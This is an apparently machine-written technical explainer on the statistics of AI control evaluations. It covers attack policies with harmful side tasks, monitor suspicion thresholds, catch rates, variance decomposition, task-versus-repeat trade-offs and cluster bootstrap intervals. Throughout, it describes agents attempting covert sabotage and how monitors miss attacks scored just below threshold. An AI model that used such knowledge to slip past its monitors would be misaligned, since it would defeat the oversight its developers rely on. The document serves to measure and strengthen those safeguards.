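# Estimating monitor catch rates in AI control evaluations when the agent's behaviour varies from run to run

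## What is measured, and where chance enters

A control evaluation tests the safeguards that a developer puts around an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools in a loop. To cover the worst case, the evaluators have the agent attempt some harm while it does ordinary work, and they count how often the safeguards stop it. The main result is the catch rate, the share of attack attempts that a monitor flags. Because the catch rate is estimated from a sample, it has some error. Part of that error comes from the agent, which can behave differently each time it runs on the same task, so repeating the evaluation unchanged would probably give a different catch rate.

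The method belongs to AI control, a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to use a capable model safely even if it is working against its developer. *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the evaluation as a game in which a red team sets up models to get past the safeguards and cause harm, and a blue team builds the monitoring and other protections. In *Simulated Control Evaluations*, Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026) describe this as replacing the agent with an "attack policy", a model configured to pursue a harmful objective alongside its legitimate work. Because the evaluators order the attack, the result measures how well the safeguards hold once an attack happens, not how likely the agent would be to attack of its own accord.

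UK AISI's *Introducing ControlArena*, which announces a software library for AI control experiments, lists their usual parts. A setting is a simulated workplace with files and tools. The agent receives a legitimate main task and, in the attack condition, a harmful side task as well. The monitor is another AI model that reads what the agent did and assigns a suspicion score. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a flag. A trajectory is one complete run of the agent on one task, including its actions and tool results. In an attack trajectory the agent attempts the side task, and in an honest trajectory it does only the main task.

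### The basic rates

Suppose evaluators use 20 tasks and run the agent on each one ten times honestly and ten times as an attacker. The counts below are invented.

| Trajectories | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, side task succeeds | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Attack, side task fails | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest, work completed | 8 | 152 | 160 |
| Honest, work not completed | 2 | 38 | 40 |

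The monitor flags 150 of the 200 attack trajectories, so its catch rate is 75% and its miss rate is 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of honest trajectories that the monitor flags, here 10 of 200, or 5%. Evaluators usually fix the false alarm rate first, because someone has to review whatever the monitor flags. They choose a share of honest trajectories that they can audit, set the threshold so that this share scores above it, and then count the attack trajectories that score above the same threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

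Safety is the rate at which attacks fail to cause harm. If a flag always stops the attack in time, an attack causes harm only when the side task succeeds and the monitor misses it. That happened in 30 of 200 attacks, so safety is 85%. Usefulness is the rate at which the agent completes honest tasks under the same safeguards. If a flag halts the run, the agent completes 152 of 200 honest tasks, or 76%, compared with 80% without a monitor.

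Other definitions give other numbers from the same table. Olmo and colleagues define safety as the probability of detecting an attack before an undetected one succeeds, which they estimate as

P(detected) / [P(detected) + P(undetected and successful)].

Here that is 150/(150 + 30), or 83%. This measure excludes the 20 attacks that failed unnoticed, since they neither did harm nor exposed the agent. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, uses a different measure in its prototype, *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). Its "percent uncaught" is the share of runs in which the side task succeeds and the monitor does not flag it, which is 15% in the table. METR also looks separately at the runs in which the side task succeeded. On those alone, the catch rate in the table would be 70% (70 of 100) instead of 75%.

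"Caught" also needs a precise definition. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts, but not how often those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. The definition also depends on when the flag is raised. *Control OSWorld* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, reports separate results for a monitor that reads the full trajectory and one that scores each step. A flag on a finished trajectory may come after the damage is done, in which case it counts as a catch only if the harm can still be undone.

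### One evaluation, step by step

METR's prototype has six main tasks and nine shorter side tasks that stand in for sabotage. The main tasks are software and research exercises that would take a person from a couple of minutes to several hours. The agent receives one main task and one side task. The monitor receives the main task and the transcript, but not the side-task instructions, and returns a number between 0 and 1. METR sets the threshold so that 5% of honest runs exceed it, then counts the uncaught runs.

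Chance enters with the choice of tasks. Another team would have picked a different six, and attacks are easier to catch on some tasks than on others. The between-task variance is the part of the error that comes from these differences. Three of METR's six main tasks are one exercise at three levels of difficulty, so the set is less varied than six unrelated tasks would be. METR lists the small task set as one of the work's two most important limitations.

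The agent then runs and produces one of many possible trajectories, which adds agent sampling variance. There is also monitor sampling variance, because the monitor is a language model too and can score the same trajectory differently on a second reading. Olmo and colleagues reduce it by scoring every trajectory three times and averaging the scores. It matters most when scores are close to the threshold for flagging a run. On the clearer and longer side tasks, METR's GPT-5 monitor missed only a tiny fraction of the successful runs and scored those just below the threshold, so a second scoring might well have caught some.

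The threshold is also an estimate. With 200 honest trajectories and a 5% false alarm rate, it depends on roughly the ten highest scores. Another 200 honest trajectories would give a different threshold, which would change the catch rate.

The last step is labelling, in which a program or a judge decides whether the side task succeeded. When Olmo and colleagues checked their judge, a language model, against attacks with known outcomes, it ranked successful attacks above failed ones almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.980, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but it overestimated the average success rate by 3.7 percentage points. This kind of error is a bias, which shifts results in the same direction each time and does not shrink with more trajectories. Labels affect the safety figure directly, and they affect the catch rate when evaluators count only successful attacks or have to decide how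 to treat refusals. Some of METR's agents declined certain side tasks. Those runs contain no attack to catch, so scoring them as misses would make the monitor look worse than it is.

### Why the same agent takes a different path

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe an agent as a cycle. The agent starts a round in some state, made up of its goal, the conversation so far, its tools and the condition of its surroundings. The model writes an output, the software around it turns the output into an action, the environment returns an observation, and the observation becomes part of the next state:

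state → output → action → observation → next state.

The model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoder usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely tokens. If two runs differ by a single token, they can issue different commands and get different results, and from then on they work from different information. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, compared repeated runs of coding agents token by token and found that they often diverge within the first few percent of the trajectory and go on to different solution strategies.

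Tools also add variation, because the same command can return a different result if a web page or database row has changed, or if a request times out. Fixing the random seed reproduces the draws under matched conditions, but as Hydari and Iqbal note, it cannot keep a web page unchanged. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, also count the framework that runs the agent, with its retries and timeouts, among the sources of variation that evaluators seldom quantify.

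Runs still differ in practice at temperature 0, even though the decoder always takes the most probable token, because computers round and the rounded total can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each step rounds back to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the problem to this order dependence, and finds that a model's output can change with the number of graphics processors, their type, and the number of requests in a batch. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), earlier work by He and Thinking Machines Lab identified the batch effect as the main source of variation at temperature 0. The server splits its sums differently for batches of different shape, so other people's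 requests can alter the arithmetic for a given request. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is chosen.

Rounding also matters above temperature 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it barely changes token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but has a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8, where sampling could already easily produce different tokens.

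Setting the temperature to 0 therefore does not make an evaluation repeatable, and it can change the behaviour being tested. DeepSWE-preview, one of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran, solved 31.4% of a set of software problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. If an agent will run at temperature 1, evaluators should test it at temperature 1 and average over several runs.

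A changed path matters for the catch rate because the monitor sees only the trajectory. Two attempts at the same side task can leave different amounts of evidence, and the honest work around it can vary in length and tidiness. The threshold then turns the monitor's graded score into a yes or a no. METR used a threshold of 0.12 for one pairing of agent and monitor. If three attack trajectories on one task scored 0.20, 0.14 and 0.09, the monitor would catch the first two and miss the third. An evaluator who ran the agent only once would record a catch or a miss for that task, depending on which trajectory the run produced.

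### Standard error and the 95% interval

If evaluators could repeat the whole evaluation many times, the catch rates would scatter around some central value. The standard error is the typical size of that scatter. Nobody has to do the repeats to estimate it. For n independent trajectories and a catch rate p, Mustahsan and colleagues give the usual formula,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 75% caught out of 200, that is √(0.75 × 0.25/200), about 3.1 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many trajectories.

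A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 69% to 81%. The 95% means that if many teams each ran such an evaluation and computed an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate.

That holds only under certain conditions. A standard exact interval for proportions has its stated coverage only if the draws are independent and the rate is constant, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that an attacker that adapts may not meet those conditions. An interval also reflects only the sources of variation included in its calculation. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tests eight monitors on finding errors in written reasoning, and states that its intervals describe sampling error over problems, not how a ninth monitor would behave.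 Such an interval would also not account for the judge's bias of 3.7 points.

The 200 attack trajectories in the invented example are not independent draws at a constant rate either. They consist of ten from each of 20 tasks. The simple formula can therefore give too large or too small an error, depending on what a "repeat" of the evaluation would change.

### These tasks, or tasks like these

In an extreme version of the example, the monitor catches every attack on 15 of the 20 tasks and none on the other five. The catch rate is still 75%. If repeating the evaluation means running new trajectories on the same 20 tasks, the catch rate will be 75% again, and the standard error is zero. If it means drawing 20 new tasks of the same general kind, the evaluators in effect have only 20 observations, one per task. The standard error is then about 10 points, and the interval runs from 56% to 94%.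 The simple formula gives a standard error of 3.1 points, which is wrong in both cases.

The two quantities to estimate are the catch rate on these exact tasks and the catch rate on the wider population of tasks they represent. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for question-and-answer benchmarks, under the names "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the selection of the questions. In NIST's data, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the population of questions it represents.

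Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, write the population version as two draws, first a task from the population and then a trajectory given that task. More runs per task can make the error on the fixed set arbitrarily small, but the population rate would remain uncertain even if the rate on every tested task were known exactly, because the rates on untested tasks would still be unknown. Treating the tested tasks as a random draw is also an assumption, and it is doubtful where somebody picked them deliberately or where several are variants of one another, as in METR's set. Extra runs do not correct for an unrepresentative mix of tasks. In Milletarì and Kundu's illustration, which carries over to catch rates, three quarters of the tasks in the population have a rate of 20% and one quarter have a rate of 80%, giving an overall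 rate of 35%. An evaluation with equal numbers of both would converge on 50%, however many runs it included.

Either quantity can be the right one. The fixed set is enough to decide which of two monitors did better on those tasks. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, must also cover tasks that were not tested. A comparison by Olmo and colleagues shows how large the error can be when results are extended to other tasks. They used 1,000 attacks in one test environment, BashArena, to predict the safety of five monitors in another, LinuxArena, with the same attacking model and a false alarm rate of 5%. The typical error was 10.1 percentage points. It fell to 3.6 points when they predicted from simulated attacks on LinuxArena's own tasks, and the 3.6 points already include the variation from drawing tasks and trajectories. Most of the 10.1 points must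 therefore come from the difference between the two environments, and more runs in BashArena would not have removed that part of the error.

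## How much agent sampling adds to the uncertainty

A short calculation gives both the error for the tested tasks and the error for the wider population of tasks. Suppose an evaluation has M tasks and N attack trajectories on each. Each task has its own catch probability p, the share of attacks on that task that the monitor would flag over unlimited attempts. Evaluators estimate p from the share caught in N attempts, then average these estimates over the M tasks.

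### The two terms

The law of total variance splits the variance of a result into two parts. The first is the average variance that remains when some background fact is known, and the second is the variance of the expected result as that fact changes. Milletarì and Kundu apply the law to agents' success rates, with the choice of tasks as the background fact, and the same steps work for catch rates.

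With the tasks held fixed, the outcome of each trajectory (caught or missed) has variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the monitor catches a trajectory on that task. Averaging over N trajectories per task divides this variance by N, and averaging over M tasks divides it by M. Agent sampling therefore adds W/(MN) to the variance of the estimated catch rate, where W, the within-task variance, is the average of p(1 − p) across tasks.

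Now let the tasks vary. The expected result is the mean of M catch probabilities. If the tasks are independent draws from a population in which p has variance B, the between-task variance, that mean has variance B/M. Adding the parts gives

variance of the catch rate = B/M + W/(MN).

Running more trajectories per task reduces only W/(MN), while adding tasks reduces both B/M and W/(MN). If the goal is to estimate the catch rate on the tested tasks alone, the variance is just W/(MN).

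Milletarì and Kundu use simulated data to show that an analyst who ignores which runs came from the same task will underestimate the uncertainty. They drew 20 success probabilities at random between 0 and 1, one per task, and simulated 20 runs on each. The overall success rate was 48%. The standard error was 0.073 when they grouped the runs by task, but 0.025 when they treated all 400 runs as if each came from a different task. The 95% interval shrank from 34–63% to 43–53%. As they increased the number of runs per task to 100, the pooled standard error kept falling, but the grouped one levelled off because there were still only 20 tasks.

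Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the pooled formula for repeated agent runs, dividing p(1 − p) by the total number of runs. Later in the same paper they give the decomposition above, which contradicts it. With enough repeats, the pooled variance falls to zero, whereas the variance in the decomposition never falls below B/M. The intervals in their results mostly fit the decomposition. For one agent tested on 53 questions with 64 trials each, they report 22.7% accuracy and an interval from 14.0% to 31.4%. The pooled formula would have given roughly 21.3% to 24.1%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already warned against pooling, since repeated answers to one question are not independent.

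### Forty tasks, five attempts each

Take an invented evaluation with 40 tasks and five attack trajectories on each. The monitor catches 180 of the 200, so the catch rate is 90%. A single outcome, caught or missed, has variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and B and W always add up to this total. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-task share of it:

ICC = B/(B + W).

At an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0, every task has the same catch probability. At an ICC of 1, all attempts on a task end the same way, so a second trajectory on that task adds no information.

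The example assumes an ICC of 0.48, which makes B 0.0432 and W 0.0468. This ICC comes from benchmarks of task success, not from measurements on a monitor. For instance, when Bjarnason and colleagues ran one coding agent ten times over 500 tasks, its score averaged 34.4% with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. On a fixed set of tasks, that deviation comes from W alone, so W is about 500 × 0.015², or 0.11. The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.23, so the ICC is about 0.50. A monitor's catches could be more or less consistent than an agent's successes at coding.

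Some published variance shares look like an ICC but measure something else. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 54% of score variance to differences between repeated runs, but the rest is variance between configurations of the agent, not between tasks.

Writing B and W in terms of the ICC turns the variance formula into

variance = [p(1 − p)/(MN)] × [1 + (N − 1) × ICC],

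where p is now the overall catch rate. The first bracket is the pooled formula. The second is the design effect, the factor by which grouping the trajectories within tasks inflates the variance. Here it is 1 + 4 × 0.48 = 2.92, so the 200 trajectories carry about as much information as 68 independent ones. The pooled standard error is 2.1 points. Multiplying by the square root of 2.92 gives the clustered standard error, 3.6 points. The rough 95% interval widens from 86–94% to 83–97%. (Two standard errors either way is a crude interval for a rate this close to 100%, and bootstrap and exact methods can do better.)

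The table gives the standard error in percentage points for three values of the ICC, with a 90% catch rate and 40 tasks in every case.

| ICC | Task population, 1 trajectory per task | Task population, 5 per task | Task population, unlimited | These 40 tasks only, 5 per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.48 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 0.9 |

At an ICC of 0.48, the choice of tasks alone accounts for 3.3 points of error. Variation between runs of the same task raises the error to 4.7 points if the evaluators run each task once and to 3.6 points if they run each task five times. Running each task more than five times could therefore reduce the error by at most 0.3 points. If the evaluators only want the catch rate on these 40 tasks, the error is 1.5 points. The pooled figure of 2.1 points overstates that error, but it is too small for an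 estimate meant to cover other tasks as well.

The ICC makes no difference with one trajectory per task, because no two outcomes then share a task and the pooled formula is correct. It matters a good deal with five trajectories per task. Repeats would usefully reduce the error if the ICC were 0.2, but at 0.8 even unlimited repeats would only reduce it from 4.7 points to 4.2.

Running N trajectories per task multiplies the single-trajectory variance by ICC + (1 − ICC)/N. In Miller's example, the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the ICC is one third. Two answers per question then cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. In the 40-task example, the largest possible reduction is 52%, and five trajectories achieve 42%.

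Monitors with the same 90% catch rate can differ widely in how their misses are spread across tasks. If a monitor catches every attack on 24 tasks and 75% of attacks on the other 16, the ICC is 0.17. If it catches every attack on 32 tasks and 50% on the other eight, the ICC is 0.44. If it catches every attack on 35 tasks and only 20% on the other five, the ICC is 0.78. A high ICC here means that the misses are concentrated in a few tasks, so evaluators should publish the catch rate for each task along with the average.

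If evaluators reran all 200 trajectories on the same 40 tasks, the results would vary with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Evaluators might take this for the full uncertainty, because the reruns would not reveal the 3.6-point error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation between reruns "prediction noise" and the variation due to the choice of questions "data noise". Analysts have to infer the data noise from how much the results differ between questions.

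### Separating the monitor from the agent

The within-task variance W still combines agent sampling with monitor sampling. Let q be the probability that the monitor flags a particular trajectory on a fresh reading. Applying the law of total variance again, this time within a task, gives W = A + S. A is the variance of q between trajectories on the same task, which is the agent's part. S is the average of q(1 − q), which is the monitor's part. If the monitor scores each trajectory K times, and the catch rate is the share of all scorings that raise a flag, then

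variance = B/M + A/(MN) + S/(MNK).

*Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) uses a formula of the same form for AI systems that search for documents before they answer. Its three levels are questions, search trajectories, and repeated readings of the documents found.

S depends on how many trajectories score near the threshold. A trajectory that the monitor flags on half of its readings contributes 0.25 to the average, while one that it flags 99% of the time contributes only 0.01. Suppose a quarter of W in the 40-task example comes from the monitor, so that A is 0.0351 and S is 0.0117. Scoring each trajectory three times instead of once would reduce the standard error from 1.53 points to 1.40 for the 40 tasks, but only from 3.62 points to 3.57 for the task population.

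Ning and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about repeated readings. Across 15 combinations of model, question set and document selection, they estimated that a single reading gave at most 9.9% more variance than the best number of readings for the same token budget. For one of their two models, though, the estimate was very uncertain, with a range extending to 57%.

The formula applies when evaluators average the flags. If they instead average the scores and compare the mean with the threshold, they are measuring a different monitor. With a threshold of 0.12, for example, readings of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.18 produce one flag out of three, but their mean of 0.13 counts as a catch. Evaluators should use the share of flags if the deployed monitor will read each trajectory once, and should average three scores before applying the threshold if the deployed monitor will do so.

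Rescoring also misses any error that all readings share, such as a threshold set slightly too high. More honest trajectories would reduce that error, but more attacks or repeated scoring would not.

A similar problem affects the judge that labels whether a side task succeeded. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that one or two factors usually accounted for most of the variance in the pipelines it examined. The most common was the choice of judge, and further replications mattered much less. A control evaluation normally tests a particular monitor, so the choice of monitor is not a source of error, but the choice of labelling judge is. Adding a second judge model may therefore reduce error more than having the first judge label the same runs again.

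This need not double the number of judge calls. *CyclicJudge* (2026) shuffles the test items and assigns the judges in rotation, so at the smallest budget each output needs only one call. In the paper's comparison, the variance of this scheme is no higher than that of picking a judge at random for each output.

### Estimating the parts

An evaluation that runs only one trajectory per task cannot separate B from W, and one that scores each trajectory only once cannot separate A from S. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks with AI judges, states that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor." An evaluation therefore needs a second trajectory for at least some tasks and a second scoring for at least some trajectories.

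With repeats, the analyst estimates W from how often outcomes on the same task differ. To estimate B, the analyst takes the variance of the M observed task rates and subtracts W/N, because those rates also contain sampling noise. Milletarì and Kundu make this correction, but Mustahsan and colleagues leave it out of their formula for the between-task variance, which biases the ICC upward when there are few repeats. Their ICC estimate for one agent on the hardest questions in a benchmark fell from 0.43 with two trials to 0.30 with 64, as expected from this bias.

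For the task population, analysts can calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the M observed task rates by √M. The observed rates vary both because tasks differ and because N is finite. The standard error should include both sources of variation, so it needs no correction itself. In the 40-task example, the rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and dividing by √40 gives the 3.6 points again. Miller recommends this task-level calculation for repeated answers.

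The ICC is therefore useful mainly for planning, and a small pilot gives a poor estimate of it. With two trajectories per question, Ning and colleagues attributed 69.5% of the variance to questions and 16.5% to trajectories. With five trajectories on the same 48 questions, the shares were 31.6% and 55.0%. An evaluator who planned from the two-trajectory figures would have concluded that repeats were nearly useless. A simpler forecast was about as accurate as the three-level formula. It uses the variance per question from a pilot and assumes that the standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions. Across three different designs, it came within 3.5% of the measured standard error, compared with 4.0% for the three-level formula.

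### More tasks or more repeats

Suppose the evaluators can afford R attack trajectories in total, so R = MN. The variance becomes

B/M + W/R.

The split of runs between tasks and repeats affects only B/M, which is smallest when M is as large as possible. With 200 runs, a 90% catch rate and an ICC of 0.48, the standard error for the task population changes as follows.

| Tasks | Trajectories per task | Standard error (points) |
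|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 1 | 2.1 |

Mustahsan and colleagues derive the same rule. In their illustration with 400 runs, the standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks and four trials per task than with ten tasks and 40 trials per task. They assume that B is five times W, which gives an ICC of 0.83, higher than any they measured with 64 trials. The rule does not depend on this assumption, and the reduction would still be 65% with an ICC of 0.48.

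Ning and colleagues tested the rule with real runs. They compared two search strategies using three designs that each used about 34 million model tokens. The broadest design, with 446 questions, two trajectories per question and one reading each, had a standard error of 1.03 points on their accuracy score. The standard error was 1.18 points with 298 questions and three trajectories per question, and 1.54 points with 174 questions, two trajectories per question and five readings each.

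Search requests added fees to the cost of tokens, however. The broadest design sent 5,435 distinct requests, and the one with five readings sent 2,128. With fees included, it is unclear from the data which of these two designs gives more precision for the money.

Control evaluations have a larger version of the same complication, since somebody has to build each task. It may need a simulated workplace, a side task that fits into it, and a way to check whether the attack worked. Let a new task cost c_task and a trajectory cost c_run. A budget then buys a number of tasks proportional to 1/(c_task + N × c_run), and the best N minimises

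(B + W/N) × (c_task + N × c_run).

When this is multiplied out, only two terms depend on N. B × c_run × N rises with N, and W × c_task/N falls. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

best N = √[(c_task/c_run) × (1 − ICC)/ICC].

If a task costs as much as a single run and the ICC is 0.48, the best N is about one. If a task costs as much as 25 runs, the best N is about five, as in the example. At that cost, it would be ten for an ICC of 0.2, and two or three for an ICC of 0.8. With an ICC of 0.48 at the same cost, any N from three to ten gives a standard error within about 3% of the minimum, so a rough guess at the ICC is good enough for planning.

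Adding tasks reduces the uncertainty only to the extent that the tasks are independent. Five variants of one exercise are closer to five runs of the same task than to five separate tasks. Miller gives the example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the standard error was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 when they were grouped by passage. If a control evaluation has 40 tasks in eight simulated workplaces, and the claim is about workplaces in general, the standard error should be calculated with the tasks grouped by workplace. Milletarì and Kundu extend their decomposition in this way, from tasks to the scenarios that contain them.

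### When the tasks are fixed

When there are no more tasks to add, or the evaluators only want to know about the ones they have, repeats are the only way to reduce the error. Every task needs at least one trajectory, but with only one each, the evaluators cannot estimate W and so cannot say how precise their answer is. In the 40-task example, one trajectory per task gives a true standard error of 3.4 points for those tasks. Without an estimate of W, the evaluators would have to use its upper limit, p(1 − p), which gives a standard error of 4.7 points.

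In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) propose repeating only some of the tasks. They estimate the average result over a fixed plan of several runs per task, but carry out only some of those runs. In one example, they have 880 coding tasks and a limit of 1,100 runs. They run every task once, run 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time, and count how often the paired runs disagree. If few pairs disagree, they can report a narrower interval. On a coding benchmark, their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%.

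Evaluators can also run more repeats on the tasks whose outcomes are least predictable. For a fixed set of tasks, the best number of trajectories on a task is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), a rule known as Neyman allocation. For the monitor that catches every attack on 32 tasks and half the attacks on the other eight, five trajectories per task give a standard error of 1.6 points for these 40 tasks. Running one trajectory on each of the 32 tasks and 21 on each of the eight uses the same 200 runs but reduces the standard error to 0.8 points. The catch rate must then be the average of the 40 task rates, because pooling the runs would give the difficult tasks too much weight.

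Nobody knows p in advance, so *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) starts with a small pilot on every task and uses the results to allocate the remaining runs. If the pilot had only two trajectories per task, the monitor would catch both attacks on about two of the eight difficult tasks, and those two would wrongly look safe. The method also doesn't reduce B/M, so the standard error for the task population would stay above 3 points however well the evaluators allocated their runs.

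Lowering the agent's temperature can reduce W without extra runs, but it can also increase B. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions on which the model's probability of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 each probability becomes either 0 or 1. W disappears, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs can no longer reduce the variance that moved from W to B. In practice, Ning and colleagues saw little benefit from setting their reading model to temperature 0. Disagreement between repeated answers fell from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the typical standard error of their comparison went from 2.36 points to 2.38.

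Comparing two monitors is easier than measuring either one if both score the same trajectories. A task that is hard for one monitor is often hard for the other, and this shared difficulty largely cancels when the analyst subtracts one catch rate from the other task by task. If each monitor's catch rate has a standard error of 3.6 points and the two are independent, the difference has a standard error of 5.1 points. If the task rates have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.8 points. Using the same trajectories, rather than only the same tasks, also cancels some of the agent's sampling variance, because both monitors score the same attempts, including any that are unusually easy or hard to catch.

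## Bootstrap and exact intervals for a catch rate

Two standard errors on either side of an estimate make a good 95% interval when estimates scatter evenly around the true value. They don't when the true catch rate is close to 100%, because an estimate can fall well below it but only slightly above it. The interval may then extend past 100%, and it shrinks to a single point if the monitor catches everything. Evaluators can instead resample the data they have (the bootstrap), compute an interval from the exact probabilities of the counts, or fit a Bayesian model.

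### The bootstrap step by step

The bootstrap imitates a repeat of the evaluation by drawing new data sets from the results already collected. With M tasks and N attack trajectories on each, the cluster bootstrap works as follows.

1. Draw M tasks at random from the M tested tasks, with replacement, so that some tasks appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include all N trajectories of each drawn task, once for every time the task appears.
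3. Compute the catch rate on the resampled data.
4. Repeat the first three steps a few thousand times.
5. Sort the catch rates and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

More repetitions make the percentiles more stable but add no information about the monitor. The result depends mainly on what the analyst draws in the first step.

### What to resample

Resampling whole trajectories is better than resampling single actions, even if the monitor scores each action separately. It keeps related actions together, since each action in a trajectory follows from the ones before it. Suppose 200 attack trajectories contain 20 harmful actions each, and the monitor flags 90% of these actions. Resampling the 4,000 actions separately gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. But if the monitor flags either all or none of the harmful actions in each trajectory, there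 are effectively only 200 observations, and the standard error is at least 2.1 points.

Single actions can also be the wrong unit to judge. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, studied trajectories in which every step used legitimate tools but the agent drifted from its authorised task. The best of nine single-step measures reached an AUROC of 0.73, while language models' scores for whole trajectories reached 0.97 to 0.99.

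The table compares four ways to resample trajectories and tasks, using the earlier example of 40 tasks with five trajectories each, a 90% catch rate and an ICC of 0.48. As before, B is the between-task variance and W is the within-task variance. The formulas omit a correction that changes these standard errors by about 1%.

| What the analyst resamples | Variance of the resampled catch rates | Standard error (points) |
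|---|---|---|
| Trajectories from one pool | (B + W)/(MN) | 2.1 |
| Trajectories within each task | (1 − 1/N) × W/(MN) | 1.4 |
| Tasks with all their trajectories | B/M + W/(MN) | 3.6 |
| Tasks, then trajectories within them | B/M + (2 − 1/N) × W/(MN) | 3.9 |

Resampling trajectories from one pool ignores their grouping by task and reproduces the pooled formula's standard error. Resampling within each task keeps the 40 tasks fixed, so it captures only the variation from agent sampling and any monitor sampling. The resulting standard error is slightly low, at 1.4 points instead of 1.5, because five outcomes vary less around their own average than around the task's true catch probability. Multiplying the variance by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of trajectories per task, corrects this. With one trajectory per task, every resample is identical, so the standard error is zero.

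Drawing whole tasks gives the right answer for the task population, even though the analyst never redraws a trajectory. Suppose the monitor has the same 90% chance of catching an attack on every task. With five attempts each, about 59% of tasks will show five catches, 33% will show four and most of the rest will show three. This scatter comes entirely from sampling, and it is already present in the task rates that the bootstrap draws from. In general, the observed task rates have variance B + W/N, and the average of M of them has variance B/M + W/(MN).

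The two-stage version draws tasks and then draws N trajectories, with replacement, from each task's own N. The variance from drawing tasks already includes all of the agent-sampling term, W/(MN). Drawing trajectories adds (1 − 1/N) of that term again, so for a simple average the method counts most of the agent-sampling variance twice. This makes the standard error too large, which errs on the side of caution, but the effect is small when tasks differ a lot. The standard error is 7% too large in the example and would be 34% too large if the tasks did not differ at all.

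*The Answer Is Not the Argument* resamples whole groups for a similar reason. Its monitors read three solutions to each of 79 physics questions, and the three share a problem statement, a reference answer and a level of difficulty. The analysis therefore resamples questions 2,000 times, keeping each question's solutions together. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in research papers, and the best AI reviewer caught 71.6% of them, with an interval from 65.6% to 76.9%. They also compared pairs of papers to see whether the weaker one drew more comments. Each paper appears in many pairs, so they resampled whole papers to get the intervals for this comparison.

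In *CLAWSBENCH*, a close parallel to a control evaluation with repeated runs, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times on each of 44 tasks in simulated email, calendar and document services. They resampled tasks to compute intervals. On the 24 tasks that tested safety, Claude Opus 4.6 with full instructions took an unsafe action in 23% of runs, with an interval from 8% to 40%. If the roughly 120 runs had been independent, the interval would have been about 15% to 31%.

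Comparing the two widths also gives a rough estimate of the ICC. For the six models that Li and colleagues tested with full instructions, the published intervals imply ICCs from about 0.3 to 0.9. Unsafe actions therefore seem to cluster by task about as strongly as task success does, although these ICCs do not directly measure how a monitor's catches cluster.

### Too few tasks

The bootstrap can resample only tasks that the evaluators ran. If a monitor fails on 5% of tasks in the population, a sample of 40 tasks has a 13% chance of containing none of them, and then no resample will contain one.

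Bootstrap intervals are also slightly too narrow when every kind of task is present. Their variance is (M − 1)/M times what it should be, and the percentiles lack the standard t interval's correction for estimating the spread from a small sample. For roughly normal data, the bootstrap interval is about 4% narrower than the t interval with 40 tasks, and about 18% narrower with ten.

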